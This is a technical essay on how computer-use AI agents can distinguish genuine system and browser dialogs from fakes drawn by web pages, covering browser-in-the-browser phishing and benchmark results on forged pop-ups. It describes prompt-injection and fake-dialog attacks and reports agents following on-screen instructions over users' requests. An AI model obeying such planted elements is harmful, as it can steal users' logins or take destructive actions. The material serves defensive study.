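# Telling genuine interface elements from fake ones in AI agent screenshots

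## What a screenshot tells an agent, and what it leaves out

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software by reading the screen and issuing clicks and keystrokes. Developers use such agents to fill in forms, test websites and carry out tasks that span several programs. The agent's model usually receives the screen as a picture. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, takes the screenshots, passes them to the model and carries out the actions it returns.

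A screenshot records the colour at each position but not which program put it there. The operating system, the browser and the web page all draw onto the same display, and a web page can draw almost anything inside its own area, including a close copy of a system dialog. Jones, Severi and colleagues (2025) tested deployed agents at Microsoft for *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents*. The architectural flaws they found included a failure to track provenance, meaning which program, document or person supplied what is on the screen.

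One sample task in Google's guide to its computer-use models is a return flight from San Francisco to Hawaii. Suppose an agent doing this task has reached the page for passenger details when a grey box appears in the middle of the screenshot. The box has a padlock icon, a line saying the system needs permission to continue, and two buttons. The operating system may have drawn it because a program requested access to files or the camera. The browser may have drawn it because the site requested the user's location. Or the page's author may have drawn a rectangle and attached a script to both buttons. The box could look the same in all three cases, but the sensible response differs in each.

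### The agent loop

The agent works in a cycle, which for a screenshot-based agent runs as follows.

1. The harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model with the user's instruction and the history so far.
2. The model chooses an action, such as "press the Continue button under the passenger details".
3. The model turns that description into coordinates.
4. The harness sends a click or keystrokes to the operating system or browser, then captures the screen again.

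Steps 2 and 3 often happen inside a single call to the model, but it pays to keep them apart. Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, write them as two functions:

a = Generate(U, H, o)  
ℓ = Ground(a, o)

Here U is the user's instruction, H the history, o the current observation, a the chosen action and ℓ the resulting list of commands. The observation o is an input to both functions, so a misleading element can cause an error in either one. In the paper's example, a user wants a customer review copied into a product's Description field. A sentence planted in the review might lead the model to choose the Title field instead. Even if the model correctly chooses Description, a misleading advertisement on the same page could lead it to coordinates inside Title. The travel agent could fail in the same two ways. It may decide to press "Allow" in the grey box because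 it mistakes the box for a system dialog, or it may decide to press the airline's own Continue button but locate a decoy with the same label.

The model outputs little more than a position for each click. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a click is a pair of pixel coordinates in the latest full-display screenshot. Google's models return positions on a 1000-by-1000 grid, and the harness scales them to the real screen. Google's newer models also return a short statement of intent with each action, but the sample code prints that statement and clicks the coordinates regardless. The click itself carries no description of its target, such as "the airline's Continue button", so it goes to whatever occupies that point when it arrives.

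Anthropic also lets the model return several actions in one response, such as a click, some typing and a key press, and instructs developers to run them in order and stop at the first failure. A click on a fake box doesn't count as a failure, because the harness clicked where the model specified. The harness then types into whatever field the click opened.

### Windows, pages and origins

Browser chrome is the part of a browser window that the browser itself draws. The instructions in *AutoGUIWorld* (2026), a project that uses image generators to produce artificial screens for agents, list the tab bar, the address bar, the bookmarks bar, extension icons and any permission prompt or download bar. In a screenshot, chrome is only a pattern of pixels, like the rest of the image, and these instructions ask an image generator to paint all of it from scratch.

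Page content is everything the browser draws for a website. The browser reads the site's code, builds a tree of the page's elements called the DOM, and renders the tree as pixels. Scripts can change the DOM at any time, so a box can appear seconds after the page has loaded, even if the user does nothing.

A web page often holds documents from several sources. An airline's page, for example, may embed an advertisement, a map and a payment form from three other companies. Browsers separate these documents by origin, the combination of scheme (such as https), host and port. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (Ahn and Lee, 2026), a study of Android agents, describes a test page that came from the same machine as the document embedded in it. The two had separate origins only because their port numbers differed, 8901 against 8902. A screenshot may not show where one document ends and the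 other begins. Even a document's address doesn't always identify its origin, because a browser can give a sandboxed document an "opaque" origin that corresponds to no address.

Programs also describe their interfaces to screen readers and similar tools through an accessibility tree. The tree lists on-screen elements with their role, name and position, such as a button labelled "Allow" at a given location. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that runs agents on several kinds of device, notes that each operating system has its own programming interfaces for building the tree. For a web page, the browser derives the tree largely from the DOM, so the names in it are mostly words the site's author wrote.

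Fake interface elements overlap with indirect prompt injection, a better-known problem in which an attacker tries to change what an agent does by planting instructions in content it reads. Anthropic warns developers that Claude sometimes follows commands found in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. A fake dialog can carry such a command, but a heading, a padlock and a button may be enough to mislead the agent about where the dialog comes from. A filter that looks for sentences addressed to an AI could miss a fake dialog without a command.

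### What different agents receive

How much the travel agent could work out about the grey box depends first on what its harness captures.

| What the model receives | Who could have drawn the grey box |
|---|---|
| An image of the page area only | The page, a document embedded in it, or a browser extension that writes into the page |
| An image of a whole desktop | Any of those, the browser, the operating system, or another program |
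| An image of a phone screen | The operating system, the app in front, a web page inside that app, or another app with permission to draw on top |
| An image plus a list of elements | The same candidates as for the image alone; the list adds roles and labels |

The page-only image is the most informative case if someone knows how the harness captured it. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* works in the pixel space of the rendered page, with no desktop or window frame around it. Google's sample code captures the page with Playwright, a browser automation library. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data for agents, found that this Playwright function leaves out browser interface elements outside the DOM, so a box that resembles a system dialog in such an image cannot be one. The harness's developer can know this in advance, but the model cannot tell from the image alone, and a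 model trained on many desktop screenshots may well treat the box as real. The inference fails if a harness captures the whole desktop and crops the result to the page area, because a genuine browser prompt that extends over the page will then appear in the image.

A screenshot of only the web page leaves out the browser's own controls. *ScaleCUA* observes that an agent without the browser's buttons may struggle with something as simple as returning to the previous page. The screenshot also leaves out genuine permission prompts, so the agent can get stuck on a page without seeing the prompt it needs to answer.

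A screenshot of the whole desktop includes those prompts again, so the ambiguity returns. The environment Anthropic describes for its desktop tool is a virtual Linux display with a window manager, a panel, Firefox and office programs, and each screenshot covers all of it. On phones, *OS-Omni* captures the entire device screen at native resolution. A phone screen has little room for a frame around an app's content, and Ahn and Lee point out that an app the user trusts can display a web document the user has no reason to trust.

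Many harnesses provide text as well as a screenshot. *ScienceBoard* (2025), a benchmark of agents on scientific software, offers four kinds of observation: the screenshot, the accessibility tree, both together, and a screenshot divided into marked regions that the model can refer to. OpenAI offers developers one route based on screenshots and another based on page text and controls. Its guide uses the term "driver" for the code that reads the environment and performs the actions, which is much of what a harness does. The meaning of "computer-use agent" also varies. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reserves the term for systems that receive only a screenshot and calls the others browser-use agents, while Jones and colleagues use it in the broader and more common sense, which includes agents that receive the DOM.

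An element list makes clicking more reliable, because the model can name "button 4" and leave the coordinates to the harness. It helps much less in showing where an element came from, because a page that draws a fake "Allow" button can also give it the role "button" and the label "Allow", so the list matches the screenshot. Information that the page cannot write is more useful for this. Google's sample code sends the page's current address as text beside each screenshot, and Anthropic's browser tool reports each tab's address and title separately from the image. The site writes the title, but the browser supplies the host name in the address. That makes the host name an out-of-band signal, meaning evidence that reaches the agent by a route other than the pixels and that page content cannot forge. It identifies the site in the tab but not who drew a particular element in the screenshot.

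### Who drew it, is it true, and did the user want it?

People tend to ask only whether a suspicious dialog is real, but that combines three questions that can have different answers.

An element's provenance is what drew it. Here, an element is fake when it appears to come from something else. Many boxes drawn by a web page are genuine, including cookie notices and an airline's login form on its own page. Refusing or ignoring a genuine element (a false rejection) is also an error, because an agent that refused every box drawn by a page could not book a flight.

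A genuine element can still carry a false message. The airline's page may show a notice that the fare expires in ten minutes, and the notice may be false even though the airline openly put it there. System records have a similar limit. Ahn and Lee note that on Android, the package name attached to an on-screen element identifies the app that supplied it but does not guarantee that the app's makers wrote every sentence shown.

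Then there is the user's authority. Ahn and Lee state the rule for an action a as a conjunction:

Allow(a) = SourceEligible(a) ∧ TaskAuthorized(a)

The first condition concerns where the data used in the action came from, and the second concerns whether the user approved this operation on this object for this recipient. An action can meet one condition and fail the other. For example, an agent may take text from an approved site but propose sending it to someone the user never mentioned, or it may write to the right person but attach a file from a disallowed source. The formula does not account for whether the data is true, so an approved source can still mislead the agent.

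A genuine prompt can still do harm. Suppose the travel site itself is hostile, and a script on its page requests access to a folder on the user's computer. The browser then shows its own prompt, naming the site and the request. The prompt should pass any test for fakes, because it comes from the browser and its wording is accurate. But the user asked for a flight to Hawaii, which doesn't require giving the site access to a folder. An agent that assumes genuine prompts are safe will press Allow anyway. Jones and colleagues describe a closely related danger, in which an attacker uses two legitimate features, file access through the browser and the installation of web apps, to lead an agent through plausible steps that end with the attacker's code running.

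### Where the attacker stands

A claim that an agent resists fake dialogs means little unless we know who could fake them. *MMA-SafetyBench* (2026) includes 200 browser tasks with deceptive page elements such as forged pop-ups, 209 desktop tasks with forged system dialogs, and 283 phone tasks with Android-style warnings and permission dialogs. Different attackers could put these elements on a real screen in each setting.

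The owner of a hostile site controls the whole page area, the timing of everything in it, and the requests that make the browser show real prompts. Jones and colleagues assume roughly this kind of remote attacker, who can shape web content, linked files and the stacking order of page elements but cannot tamper with the agent's platform or the model's weights.

The attacker may control only an advertisement or other third-party content on an honest page. In Ahn and Lee's version, this content is the body of an embedded document, and the attacker cannot alter the user's request, the host app, the browser or the operating system. Choudhary and colleagues allow the attacker to control the text, images, layout and interactive elements within the untrusted region, and assume that the attacker may know the defence and adapt to it. Their evaluation treats the application's developer as trusted, and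 their system hides third-party content from the model that chooses actions. This suits an honest airline site with a malicious advertisement. On a hostile booking site, the developer is the attacker, so the system would need another way to decide which parts of the page to trust.

On a phone, an installed app fills most of the screen whenever it is in front, and an agent that reads the screen through the accessibility interface receives the app's text along with everything else. Some apps can also draw over others. Ahn and Lee cite Cloak and Dagger, earlier work on Android which showed that an app with both permission to draw overlays and access to the accessibility service has almost complete control over what the user sees and does. Their own test of app-level provenance assumes that the operating system accurately records which app supplied each element.

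*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) considers an attacker who can run code in the user's desktop session with ordinary privileges but no administrator access. A malicious application, a browser extension or a compromised software component would be enough to provide this access. The attacker cannot change the agent's code, its standing instructions or its connection to the model. Yet in one of Xu's attacks, the hostile program covered the entire 1920-by-1080 screen with its own window. The address bar in a desktop screenshot offers some evidence against a website's fakes, because the site does not normally draw there. It is worth very little against this attacker, because a program that can cover the whole screen can also draw a fake address bar.

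## Finding the boundary between system-drawn and page-drawn pixels

An attacker who controls only a website can draw inside the page area and almost nowhere else. A harness that knows where the page area is can therefore rule out the page as the source of anything outside it. Browser designers faced this problem with human users long before agents existed. Eric Lawrence, an engineer who has worked on Internet Explorer, Chrome and Edge, described the boundary in *The Line of Death*, a January 2017 post on his blog, text/plain. The browser usually controls the top of its window, where the tabs and address bar are, and the site controls the pixels below. The "line of death", a name Lawrence had heard from others, runs between the two, and a user who trusts anything below it is in danger.

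Lawrence qualifies the idea because the site also supplies some of what appears above the line. He divides the window into four zones.

| Zone | What it holds | What the site controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The icon and page title in the tab | Everything shown |
| 2 | The domain name in the address bar | Which domain it registers, but over https the name correctly identifies the connected site |
| 3 | The path, which follows the domain name | Everything shown |
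| 4 | The page area | Everything shown |

The browser draws the first three zones, but a hostile site can still put a bank's name and logo in its tab. Zone 2 is more useful, though even an accurately displayed domain name can mislead, because anyone can register a domain that joins a payment company's name to an extra word.

Chrome's address bar is also an editing field, so text that someone types or drags into it stays visible even if they never press Enter. Lawrence describes a page that gets a user to drag an address into the bar and then changes its own content to match. An agent could cause the same mismatch by accident if it types an address and the Enter key press is lost. The next screenshot would show the new address above the old page, which is one reason to read the address from the browser instead of the screenshot.

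Genuine browser elements also extend below the line, because the strip above it has little room for a prompt. Line of Trust's *Systematization and Project Roadmap* (2017), from a student project at the University of Virginia, points out that real alert boxes appear over page content, where a page can draw imitations of them. Chrome's designers once gave some prompts a small arrow that reached up across the line, since a page's code cannot draw above it. Lawrence found the treatment inconsistent, as one kind of box overlapped the line, another only touched it, and login dialogs had no arrow. Some sites started drawing fake arrows, and Chrome seems to have dropped the real ones by version 70.

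A fake permission prompt can't grant a permission, but it is still useful to a scammer. Lawrence explains that when a user presses Block on a genuine prompt, the browser stops the site from asking again. The site can show a fake prompt any number of times, and trigger the genuine one only after the user presses Allow on the fake. An agent that presses Allow on the fake shows the scammer that it will probably press Allow on the genuine prompt too.

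A page can request full-screen mode, which removes the boundary because every pixel then belongs to Zone 4. Internet Explorer on Windows 8 had a similar weakness in ordinary use, because its full-screen design hid the browser's controls until the user made a gesture. A Microsoft tester built a copy of PayPal that intercepted those gestures and displayed fake indicators. Since version 105, Edge has let an installed web app's author control nearly every pixel of the app's window. Lawrence thinks virtually all phone systems lack trustworthy pixels, because they have so little screen space that one app can imitate another or the operating system.

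### Browser windows drawn inside a page

A picture-in-picture attack draws a whole browser window inside the page area, complete with address bar and padlock. The name comes from research on phishing, the use of fake sites to steal logins and other private data. *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) tested the technique on human users. In January 2007, a participant in a web standards mailing list wrote that he didn't see how "a browser in a browser" opened from an email could fool him. Staikos (2007) replied that only a customisable interface could get around the problem, unless the user investigated how the window related to the windows around it.

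In March 2022 a security researcher known as mr.d0x applied the idea to login pop-ups and called it browser-in-the-browser. Many sites have a button for signing in with a Google, Microsoft or Apple account, which normally opens a small second window with the provider's login form. In the attack, the page draws a fake version of that window. Its address bar shows the provider's true address, while an embedded document inside the frame loads a login form from the attacker's server. People who follow the usual advice to check the address are reading text that the attacker wrote. *Browser In The Browser (BITB) Attack* (Segurança Informática, 2022) reprints this description from the original post. The researcher also published templates imitating Chrome on Windows and macOS, in light and dark versions.

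By April 2022, Pernet (2022) had reported in *"Browser in the Browser" attacks* that attackers were using the browser-in-the-browser technique against government bodies, including in Ukraine. Kopriva (2023), in *HTML phishing attachment with browser-in-the-browser technique*, still considered it far from ubiquitous.

Criminals can now buy phishing kits that include a fake browser window. Push Security's *Analyzing the latest Sneaky2FA Browser-in-the-Browser phishing page* describes one in Sneaky2FA, a kit sold as a service. ThaiCERT's *Sneaky2FA Attack Toolkit Upgrades Browser-in-the-Browser Techniques to Steal Microsoft 365 Accounts* covered the finding in November 2025. The window changes its appearance to match the visitor's operating system and browser. The form inside it passes the login through to Microsoft, so the attacker gets an active session as well as the password. Push Security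 also found the technique in a second kit, Raccoon0365.

Reports have continued through 2026. In January, Help Net Security's *Browser-in-the-Browser phishing is on the rise* (2026) described attackers reviving and refining the method. In June, Help Net Security's *New Browser-in-the-Browser phishing uses fake login popups to steal Microsoft 365 credentials* (2026) covered a campaign that Palo Alto Networks' research team had analysed. Its fake window could imitate Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari on three desktop systems, and the user could drag it. In August, The Hacker News' *CTM360 Uncovers Over 3,000 Recruitment Phishing URLs* (2026) reported on fake job interviews that led to the same kind of window. The security company CTM360 had counted more than 3,000 of the campaign's URLs in two months. The most recent report, Abdullahi's *Fake AI Marketing Sites Put a Browser Inside Your Browser*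 (7 October 2026), described sites that impersonate ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Muse to steal logins for advertising accounts.

Most of these findings come from companies that sell security products, and none includes the share of phishing that uses a fake window. Push Security says that phishing pages that relay a login without a fake window remain far more common. From this evidence, builders should expect agents to encounter fake windows, but they can't tell how often.

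Several of the sites also screen their visitors. Sneaky2FA's page requires a bot check and sends unwanted visitors to a harmless Wikibooks page, and the June campaign redirected suspected bots to a Microsoft help page. A scanner that visits an address before the agent may therefore receive a different page than the agent does.

Imitation is easier on phones because the browser's address bar is often hidden. Line of Trust noted in 2017 that most major mobile browsers hid it by default. In 2019 the developer Jim Fisher demonstrated a fake he called the inception bar. After the user scrolled down and Chrome's real address bar disappeared, his page drew a false one in its place. On phones, the fake job interviews may use a full-screen login page with no window frame. However, Silent Push's *New Phishing Campaign Uses Browser-in-the-Browser Attacks to Target Video Gamers/Counter-Strike 2 Players*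 found fakes designed for desktop screens, with no convincing mobile version.

### How well people notice the boundary

Two experiments tested whether people use the boundary when it is visible. In one, reported in *Why Phishing Works* (2006), Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst showed 22 students and university staff 20 websites in Firefox and warned them that any might be fraudulent. One fake PayPal site imitated the browser's address bar, status bar and security indicators, and 81% of participants judged it genuine. Another page, which contained a screenshot of the real PayPal site, fooled 50%. The most successful fake, which fooled 91%, copied a bank's home page at a domain that replaced the "w" in "west" with two v's, and it had no imitation browser chrome.

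Five of the 22 participants looked only at the contents of each page, and they had the five lowest scores, 6 to 9 correct out of 19. Others noticed the padlock in the browser's own controls but gave more weight to padlocks drawn inside the page, ignoring that a padlock's meaning depends on its position.

Jackson and colleagues ran their experiment in September 2006 with 27 people, who first logged in to the real PayPal and Bank of the West sites and then classified 12 test sites. For the picture-in-picture attacks, the researchers wrote an imitation of Internet Explorer 7 in JavaScript. Clicking its padlock opened false certificate details, and users could drag the window inside the page. Participants classified these fakes as legitimate 63% of the time, and lookalike domains without a browser warning 48% of the time. The paper treats the two attacks as equally effective.

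Some of the fake windows had silver frames that matched the computer's theme, and others had blue frames that didn't. Both kinds fooled 63% of participants, and most participants struggled to see the wrong colour even when the researchers pointed it out afterwards. Lawrence recalls that when he worked on the Internet Explorer team, visitors from a large financial company showed him a print of a picture-in-picture attack that had fooled their entire information security department. He saw at once that the outer window had the Windows Vista style and the inner one the Windows XP style, and was dismayed that they had not. That day he gave up on personalised browser themes as a defence. Later designs that rely on coloured borders and personal images have to overcome the same inattention.

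The experiment mainly tested extended-validation certificates. A company had to prove its legal identity to obtain one, and Internet Explorer 7 then turned the address bar green. Jackson and colleagues divided the participants into three groups. One saw green bars and read the browser's help text about them, the second saw green bars without an explanation, and the control group saw none. The green bar did not significantly help participants against either attack. Those who had read the help text accepted the fake windows more often than the control group did (p = .042). Several of them had concluded from the text that every phishing page would trigger a warning, so a page without one seemed safe. In a later eye-tracking study by Van Oorschot, Sobey and colleagues (2008), no participants noticed the corresponding indicator in an unmodified Firefox.

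Only three of Jackson's 27 participants rejected every picture-in-picture attack. Two had tried a right-click menu or an advanced certificate feature that the imitation lacked. The third distrusted all pop-up windows, so none of the three relied on where the window was.

Both samples were small, and the browsers are now two decades old. Participants also had instructions to look for fakes, so people busy with something else would probably do worse. The results are not direct evidence about AI models, but they show that a boundary on the screen is of little use to someone who doesn't check it. A harness can compare coordinates on every screenshot.

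### Screenshots that hold only the page

When a screenshot captures only the page, as with Playwright or Anthropic's browser tool, the boundary is the edge of the image. Any browser chrome or system dialog in the image is therefore fake, including an address bar or a second browser window with a login form. The harness can include this fact in the text that accompanies each screenshot, or prevent the model from treating an address in the image as evidence.

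Some imitations are harmless. A help article may include a picture of a permission prompt, and some companies provide remote desktops through a web page, where the address bar inside the page may be the genuine address bar of a browser on another computer. The rule still holds for the local machine, but an agent meant to operate the remote one needs a separate boundary for that screen.

A developer should confirm which kind of capture the harness makes, because function names can mislead and settings change. One quick check is to open a test page that requests the user's location, leave the browser's prompt open, and take a screenshot with the harness's usual method. If the prompt appears in the screenshot, the capture includes more than the page and the rule does not apply. If it doesn't appear, the check is worth repeating with a file picker and a system dialog, since the browser and the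 operating system may draw these differently.

### A 1920-by-1080 desktop

A desktop capture has no such edge, so the harness must calculate one from window geometry. This includes the location, size and stacking order that the operating system reports for each window, and the area that the browser gives to the page. The harness can't rely on searching the image for where the toolbar seems to end, because a page can draw a toolbar. A script in the page could report some of these numbers, but the site's own code can overwrite them. The harness also has to convert units to pixels, since at 125% display scaling a toolbar 96 units high takes up 120 pixels in the screenshot.

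Suppose one browser window fills the screen except for a taskbar in the bottom 40 rows. The tabs and toolbars take up the top 120 rows. Counting from zero, the page area covers columns 0 to 1919 and rows 120 to 1039, or about 85% of the screen. Let P be the combined page areas of all open windows, in this case just one. For an attacker who controls only websites, two rules follow:

pixel outside P → no web page drew it  
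pixel inside P → position does not identify the source

Now a dialog appears in columns 710 to 1209 and rows 400 to 679. It lies entirely inside P, so its position proves nothing.

If a dialog looks like a login pop-up, the operating system's list of windows can show whether it is genuine. A genuine login pop-up is a separate browser window, so the list should include a window at the dialog's coordinates. If the list contains only the main window, the page drew the pop-up. This test doesn't work for every genuine element, since a browser may draw a permission prompt without registering a separate window.

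People can test a pop-up by trying to drag it out of the browser, as Help Net Security recommended in January. A window drawn by the page cannot move past the page's edge. Jackson and colleagues also suggested maximising the window, because their fake could not fill the screen. That test is no longer reliable, because a fake maximise button can now switch the page to full-screen mode. Dragging still works, but it requires the agent to operate an element that the attacker may control, and the window list gives the same information without a click.

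A second dialog covers columns 20 to 399 and rows 90 to 329. Its top 30 rows lie over the toolbar, so no web page drew that part, but a page could have drawn some of the rest. A hostile page could trigger a genuine prompt and draw a matching panel directly beneath it, with extra text and another button. The two would look like one dialog, although the lower button belongs to the page. Before clicking, the harness has to establish that the target pixel belongs to the same element as the pixels above row 120.

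The dialog may also be a real browser window that a hostile site opened. Its frame would be genuine, but the page area inside it must be added to P. Dhamija and colleagues tested a version of this attack by placing a fraudulent pop-up over Bank of America's real home page, and it fooled 36% of participants. The browser also draws tooltips and drop-down lists, which can extend past the edge of a page, but the site's author wrote the text in them.

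In the third case, the agent clicks a video and the page switches to full-screen mode, so P now covers all 1,080 rows. The screenshot shows a desktop with a taskbar and a browser, and the browser's address bar shows the right domain at the usual height. Because P covers the whole screen, the harness can't use position to tell whether any of these elements are genuine. If it still used row 120 as the boundary, it would accept the fake address bar as genuine, so it needs to read the geometry again for each screenshot.

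The safest response is to send the browser or window manager a command to leave full-screen mode before the agent handles a login or a dialog. Clicking an exit button in the screenshot would not be enough, because the page may have drawn that too. Once the window returns to its normal size, the harness can take a new screenshot and recalculate P.

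## Judging a dialog by its appearance

When a dialog lies entirely inside the page area, its position doesn't show whether it is genuine. The easiest way to handle such a dialog is to let the model judge from the screenshot whether it is real. This needs no support from the operating system or browser, and it works wherever a harness can take a screenshot. It is also the default when a developer adds no other check.

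### Pop-ups in 2024

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) ran an early test of how models respond to unexpected pop-ups. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 easy desktop tasks from OSWorld and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena, two standard test environments for agents. Each pop-up contained a short phrase to attract attention, an instruction to click, and a label that made the box resemble a button. If an agent also received a list of elements, the researchers added matching text to the list.

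In the default version, the attacker knew the user's request and summarised it in the attention phrase. The instruction usually gave the exact coordinates of the pop-up. Agents clicked the pop-up in 86% of the steps where one was present, averaged over all models and set-ups. The rate averaged 92.7% on the desktop tasks and 73.1% on the web tasks, and it was at least 60% for every model in every set-up.

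The researchers then added a line to the agent's standing instructions telling it to ignore pop-ups. For GPT-4-Turbo working from screenshots alone, the click rate rose from 93.3% to 95.9%. A longer version, which also told the agent to ignore any clicking instructions on the screen, lowered the rate to 52.0%. Across the three set-ups they tested, the longer version cut the rate by about a quarter in relative terms. Zhang and colleagues warn that it could also make an agent ignore useful, genuine instructions.

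Repeating the warning at every step helped more, but the agent still clicked at least one pop-up in 32% of tasks. When the researchers removed two words from the pop-ups' text, that share rose to 44%.

The researchers designed these pop-ups to look suspicious to people, and they were not close copies of system dialogs. The screenshot-only agent clicked a blank pop-up in only 2.4% of steps. When the written instruction was to click "here" rather than at given coordinates, the rate fell from 93.3% to 11.3%. Much of the 86% therefore reflects agents obeying text on the screen, which is ordinary indirect prompt injection, rather than mistaking where a dialog came from.

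Reading the model's reasoning would not have caught every case. In one example, the agent wrote that it would click the departure field on an airline's site, which was correct, but then produced coordinates that followed the pop-up's instruction.

### Forged system dialogs on a desktop

*MMA-SafetyBench* tests something closer to the grey box on the airline's page. Its 1,083 test cases cover web, desktop and phone tasks, as well as documents and video. The researchers took recordings of ordinary tasks and replaced the image at one step in each with another that contained a forged element in the style of its surroundings. Nine models received the same images. In the desktop cases, an attack succeeded if the model's next click would have landed on the forged dialog's target button.

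The mean success rate was 63.69% on the desktop, 51.24% on phones and 43.00% on the web. GPT-5 clicked the target in 75.12% of the desktop cases and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 42.58%.

A model can accept a fake dialog as genuine and still miss its button. In one case, a forged login dialog appeared while the model was trying to open a database of natural products. The model stated that it would click the authorise button, but its coordinates fell outside it. The researchers therefore also counted cases in which the model accepted the fake request but missed, or abandoned the user's task. On this broader measure, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's desktop rate rises to 78.95% and GPT-5's to 93.78%.

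The standing instructions made the default test harder to pass. For the desktop tasks, the researchers told the models to handle every system dialog themselves, to trust on-screen prompts and not to pause for a person to check. They repeated the test with neutral instructions not to prioritize a dialog over the user's request unless the task clearly needed it. In a third version, they used two sentences at the start of the instructions to ask the model to refuse malicious or illegal activity.

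| Model | Default instructions | Neutral instructions | Safety sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.12% | 66.99% | 29.19% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 42.58% | 37.32% | 17.22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.68% | 65.07% | 20.10% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 14.35% | 35.89% | 8.61% |
| GLM-4.6V | 84.69% | 76.08% | 46.89% |
| Mean of all nine models | 63.69% | 59.17% | 30.09% |

The table shows the percentage of forged desktop dialogs in which the model clicked the target. Averaged over all five kinds of task, the rate was 55.20% with the default instructions, 50.60% with the neutral ones and 19.54% with the safety sentences. Removing the order to trust dialogs therefore lowered the average rate only slightly, while a general request to refuse harmful activity lowered it much more.

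This is probably because many of the forged dialogs prompted the model to do something alarming, such as resetting the device or deleting a database table. A model can refuse to do that without working out whether the dialog is genuine. The safety sentences would probably help less against a fake login box in a task that requires a login. The models completed 84.03% of the tasks when there was no attack, but *MMA-SafetyBench* gives no such figure with the safety sentences in place, so it's unclear how many legitimate actions the sentences would block.

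The test has other limits. The models only predicted clicks, which no computer carried out, so the test did not measure any resulting damage. The 209 desktop attacks came from just 42 distinct tasks. The images were fixed in advance, so an attacker could not adapt them to each model. The test also had no matching set of genuine dialogs, so a model that refused every dialog would have scored perfectly. Newer models have replaced several of those tested, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for current agents.

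### Dialogs that match the task

A dialog is more convincing if it refers to what the agent is doing. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, built such dialogs for OS-Blind, a benchmark of 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is always harmless. In fifty of the tasks, a pop-up blocks the agent's work. One model describes the three most recent screenshots, and another uses the description to write a dialog explaining why the current action cannot continue. The dialog has one button to accept this explanation and one to reject it.

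Either button closes the dialog. Ding and colleagues considered this an improvement on the 2024 pop-ups, which stayed on the screen and could block an agent even if it recognised the problem and correctly tried to close them.

The researchers ran each task three times and counted it as a failure if the agent accepted the false explanation even once. Claude 4.5 Sonnet failed 94% of the tasks, six open-source models failed 92% to 100%, and Claude 4.5 Opus, a larger model from the same family as Sonnet, failed 44%. Opus's failure rate in a single run is therefore between about 15% and 44%.

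Claude Sonnet also did much worse than Claude Opus on a stricter measure. The share of pop-up tasks it failed all three times was 60 percentage points higher. The researchers found that Opus sometimes considered where a box came from and concluded that it was not a legitimate Chrome dialog, while Sonnet tended to assume the boxes were genuine.

So a model can use appearance to reject some fakes, and a more capable model may do it much better. But this test had no genuine dialogs for comparison either, so it can't show whether Opus spotted faults in the fakes or distrusted any dialog that interrupted its work. A developer would need to know, because an agent that distrusts all such dialogs would also fail to answer real permission prompts.

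The scoring counts clicking the reject button as safe, but on a malicious page both buttons may run the same script. An agent that thinks a dialog is fake should ignore it or close the tab with a browser command.

### Live attacks on phones

In *GhostEI-Bench* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), agents operated Android emulators through a harness that carried out their actions. In 75 of the 110 test cases, a fake overlay or text message appeared during the task. A helper app waited for a particular action, such as the agent opening a certain app, and then drew the fake element on the live screen.

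The researchers measured a vulnerability rate that leaves out cases where the agent failed for ordinary reasons:

vulnerability rate = (full attack successes + partial attack successes) / (all cases − ordinary failures)

GPT-5 had the lowest attack success rate at 16.43%, or 12 of the 73 cases left after excluding 37 ordinary failures. Every other agent had a rate between 40% and 56.25%. These figures cover all 110 cases, including 24 in which the user gave a harmful instruction and 11 in which sensitive data was already on the phone. The overlays and messages were the most successful type of attack.

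GPT-5 did much worse on the phone tasks in *MMA-SafetyBench*, where it clicked the attacker's target 48.06% of the time. The two tests used different tasks, fakes and scoring rules. In *MMA-SafetyBench*'s default phone instructions, the researchers also told the model to deal with urgent dialogs immediately and not to ask the user's permission. A failure rate therefore applies to a model with a particular harness and instructions, and a developer who changes either should measure the rate again.

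More thinking did not reliably make agents less vulnerable. Chen and colleagues gave two agents a reflection step, in which the agent reviews its own progress. GPT-4o's vulnerability rate fell from 54.87% to 48.75%, and the rate for a chat version of GPT-5 fell from 41.67% to 34.62%. When the researchers turned on explicit reasoning in two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate stayed at 40% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 55.12% to 60%.

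An attacker targeting a phone agent may not need a fake dialog. Chen and colleagues cite *Hijacking JARVIS* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), which found that third-party content shown inside an app can systematically mislead phone agents. An agent that is careful only with pop-ups could still be misled by an advertisement or a message in a feed.

### Training a separate judge

It is reasonable to keep improving models' visual judgement. Some harnesses can access only pixels, for example when the agent controls a remote computer through a video connection. Many fakes are clumsy, and a model can catch a misspelled company name or an implausible request. Newer models may also do better. GPT-5's vulnerability rate on the phone tests was less than a third of GPT-4o's.

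Progress has been uneven, though. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a small model, had the lowest rate on the forged desktop dialogs, far below GPT-5's. Its rate more than doubled under the neutral instructions, so the low rate may have had little to do with caution.

*Don't Click That* (Zhang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes DUDE, a system that uses a separately trained model to check an agent's clicks. This evaluator receives the screenshot, the user's task and the coordinates of the proposed click. It labels the click as legitimate, ineffective or deceptive, and outputs its confidence. The click goes ahead only if it is labelled legitimate; otherwise, the agent has to look for a different action.

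Training rewards the evaluator for being right and penalises some mistakes much more heavily than others:

reward = γ if the label is correct  
reward = −α · ω · γ if the label is wrong

Here γ is the evaluator's confidence, between 0 and 1. The factor α reduces the penalty in ambiguous cases, such as a click near the edge of a button. The weight ω is 1 when the evaluator rejects a useful click and 10 when it approves a deceptive one.

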